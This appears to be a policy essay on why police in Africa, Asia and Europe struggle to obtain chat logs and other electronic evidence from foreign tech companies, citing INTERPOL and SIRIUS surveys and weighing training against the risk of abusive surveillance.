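In 2025 the international police organisation INTERPOL surveyed its African members, and 36 of 49 countries replied. Its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) found that 94% of the agencies lacked sufficient digital forensics tools and 78% had inadequate budgets, equipment and specialist staff. Only 17% of the countries had cybercrime units with more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. 89% of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the biggest obstacle to their investigations.

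The previous year's results were similar. Nairametrics' *Cybercrime accounts for more than 30% of all reported crimes* (2025) reports that 95% of African countries said their training, tools and resources were inadequate, and that only 29% had a digital evidence repository. Police who want more funding have an incentive to overstate these shortages, but a unit of fewer than ten people would still struggle to investigate the fraud, examine the phones and draft requests to foreign companies.

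Missing laws seem to be a smaller problem than missing equipment. In INTERPOL's survey, 83% of countries had a dedicated cybercrime law. Worldwide, 134 states (69% of UN members) had criminal offences largely in line with the Budapest Convention by December 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. But a country can make online fraud a crime without giving its police a proper procedure for obtaining chat logs. In INTERPOL's African survey, 31% of countries called for urgent legal reform, particularly on AI-facilitated fraud, preserving digital evidence and getting data from abroad.

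INTERPOL (2026) also surveyed 18 countries in Asia and the South Pacific for a report covering January 2024 to March 2025. It found gaps in forensic tools, training and technical capacity there too, though its summary gives no percentages. Some countries had comparatively advanced institutions, while many developing countries and small island states had few resources. Two-thirds of the surveyed countries had adopted AI tools for work such as digital forensics and detecting threats.

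European police are better equipped, but 42% of the 197 EU officers SIRIUS surveyed between August and November 2025 had never been trained to request data from foreign companies. Only 8% were very familiar with the e-Evidence rules, which were due to apply within a year, and 40% did not know them at all. Judges and prosecutors did somewhat better. In a separate survey of 63 of them, 17% had never been trained in cross-border requests, although 59% did not know enough about at least some of the ways to get data from abroad. SIRIUS circulated that survey partly on its own platform, so the average European prosecutor may well know less.

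None of these surveys shows how often a request from Ghana or Cambodia fails. SIRIUS also received answers from 22 judges and prosecutors in 13 countries outside the EU, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. INTERPOL covers both regions but doesn't count requests to companies. A global study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) drew on answers from 69 governments, but it was published in 2013 and is too old to be much use now. The surveys also give no staff numbers for central authorities. In a small country, one overworked lawyer could delay every request without the problem showing up in any published figure.

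### Why requests fail

About a quarter of the EU requests that SIRIUS counted in 2024 produced no data. Europol and Eurojust asked 12 companies why requests usually fail, but they don't say how many failed for each reason. None of the companies was an AI specialist, though Google, Meta and Microsoft all run chatbots.

Police often fail to identify the account. If the teacher had only Daniel's first name and photograph, OpenAI could not find him. A phone number may not be enough either. The companies warned that it does not always identify one user. Some officers send their request to the wrong company within a corporate group, which would be an easy mistake with OpenAI if they didn't know where the user lived. Others ask for data that the provider doesn't hold.

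Another common mistake is to ask for too much. Europol and Eurojust advise police not to request a "full dump" of an account. The officer investigating Daniel could instead ask for the account holder's details, the login records and the chats from the four months when he was writing to the teacher. If the chats revealed other victims, she could make a second request for earlier months. That would take longer, but a judge or company could more easily see why she needed each part.

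Requests for chats can also fail because they don't show probable cause. Without the screenshot, police would know that Daniel had an email address and that the teacher had lost money, but not that his ChatGPT account was linked to the loss. Officials outside the EU seem to find these requests harder to write. In the SIRIUS survey, 29% of them (only about six people) named drafting as one of their three main problems with requests to other non-EU countries, compared with 14% of EU judges and prosecutors. The question covered legal standards in general, including probable cause.

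Fewer than 10% of police in the EU listed companies' insistence on English among their main problems. The officer in Accra already works in English, but the officer in Phnom Penh needs a translation. If it is poor, an American lawyer could send the request back with questions even when the evidence is good, adding weeks or months.

The teacher's loss may also seem too small to the country that receives the request. $40,000 is more than ten times Ghana's annual output per person, but the overstretched office in Washington also handles murders, terrorism and frauds worth millions. Police could improve their chances by looking for other victims of the same account and combining the losses in one request, but they would risk losing the chats while they looked.

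Data is often lost this way. In the SIRIUS survey, 41% of EU judges and prosecutors had asked a foreign company in 2024 for data that was already gone. Another 43% had made no requests to foreign companies, so about seven in ten of those who made requests had this problem. A third of the officials affected said it had significantly changed the outcome of a case. If an officer spends six weeks perfecting a request before asking for preservation, OpenAI may have already erased the chats.

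### What training and guidance have achieved

The most encouraging figures come from the EU, where the share of requests in the SIRIUS count that produced data rose from 58% in 2018 to 76% in 2024. The number of requests more than tripled over the same period. Companies partly credited SIRIUS's training for the improvement. But the share of police who had received training rose only from 51% to 58%, so other changes, such as better online portals, probably helped too. The figures mostly concern large companies that police contact often, and officers may succeed less often with newer AI companies.

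Some countries send requests through a specialist office, which SIRIUS calls a single point of contact. Companies and police both praise these offices, but countries that have them got data only slightly more often in 2024, in 77% of cases compared with 73% elsewhere. Europol and Eurojust suggest that the gap is small because requests to the eight companies have become routine. A specialist office might make more difference with OpenAI, because many officers have never read its rules.

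Cyprus improved much faster. It sent fewer than 30 requests in 2023 and got data from none of them. In 2024 it sent 712 and got data in 92% of cases, the best rate in the EU. The report doesn't explain how, though an explanation could help other small countries.

In Africa, the Council of Europe and the EU have paid for training in eight countries, including Ghana, on cybercrime law, handling electronic evidence and international cooperation. Ghana then became one of three African centres for a follow-up project, GLACY-e, which was due to run from August 2023 to January 2026, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana, Europe sign protocol on cybercrime*. INTERPOL has also run courses, including a workshop in Harare in December 2025 on extracting evidence from phones. Where suspects are local, that skill may be the most useful, because police can avoid sending a request abroad.

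Training organisers mostly report who attended and what they studied, not whether the attendees' later requests succeeded. INTERPOL (2026) credits four joint operations with more than 1,500 arrests. This shows that African police can work together across borders, but not how many of the cases used data from foreign companies or ended in convictions. INTERPOL recommends that cybercrime units start recording how much of their evidence courts accept. Trainers could test a course by comparing an agency's requests in the year before it with those in the year after.

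UNODC publishes a practical guide to requesting electronic evidence, with model forms for preservation, emergency disclosure and mutual legal assistance. Using a form makes an officer less likely to leave out the account name or the dates, but the officer still has to supply the facts that show probable cause. UNODC does not appear to have published figures on whether requests that use its forms are more successful. Company portals have the same strengths and limits. In the EU, 61% of police prefer them to email or other channels, but an officer still has to know which data to ask for.

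The Budapest Convention's 24-hour contact points could stop many chats from disappearing. But only 13 African countries had ratified the Convention when INTERPOL wrote its 2026 report, and INTERPOL found that even those countries ran their contact points inconsistently. A contact point doesn't help the officer in Accra if nobody answers on a Saturday night or if she has never heard of it.

The UN convention would extend contact points to many more countries. It contains a chapter on technical assistance, but Article 54 only requires states to "consider" helping each other, according to their capacity. A poor country could ratify the treaty, take on the duty to answer requests from dozens of governments and receive no money to do it.

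Training more police will also lead to more requests, which the receiving country has to process. An Irish official told Europol and Eurojust that Ireland expected a considerable volume of e-Evidence orders and was setting up a new office to handle international cooperation. If the United States doesn't expand its own office, Ghana's requests may improve but wait longer for an answer.

### Helping police who abuse their powers

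More capacity also does harm if the police use it against critics. INTERPOL recommends minimum budgets for cybercrime units that include IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to identify or locate phones nearby. Police can use these to find scammers, but also to identify people at a protest. Drafting courses carry a similar risk, because an officer who has learned what an American judge needs could write a more convincing fraud charge against a journalist.

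Supporters of training can reply that police who can't get chat logs still make arrests. They may rely on confessions, which in some countries they obtain by beating suspects. Or they may charge whoever was at the keyboard, who in a scam compound may be a trafficking victim. Records of workers' debts and punishments, like those in the Poipet network's chats, could help a victim prove that he was forced to work. Training also teaches officers to name one account, limit the dates and explain why they need the data, which protects everyone else.

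That reply is much stronger for some kinds of help than for others. When donors train prosecutors and central authorities to write requests, someone in another country still reads each request and can refuse it, but police can use an IMSI catcher without anyone outside the force knowing. Donors could therefore fund legal training and preservation first, and hold back surveillance equipment until independent judges control its use. Anjum and Abdalla make a similar argument about the proposed protocol to the UN convention, saying that governments should look at both the new police powers and the safeguards that come with them.

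This approach would leave some victims without help. The teacher in Phnom Penh did not choose her country's police, and she needs her money back as much as the one in Leeds does. But donors could help her by paying for translators and for lawyers in Cambodia's central authority, and every request for Daniel's chats would still have to go before an American judge.
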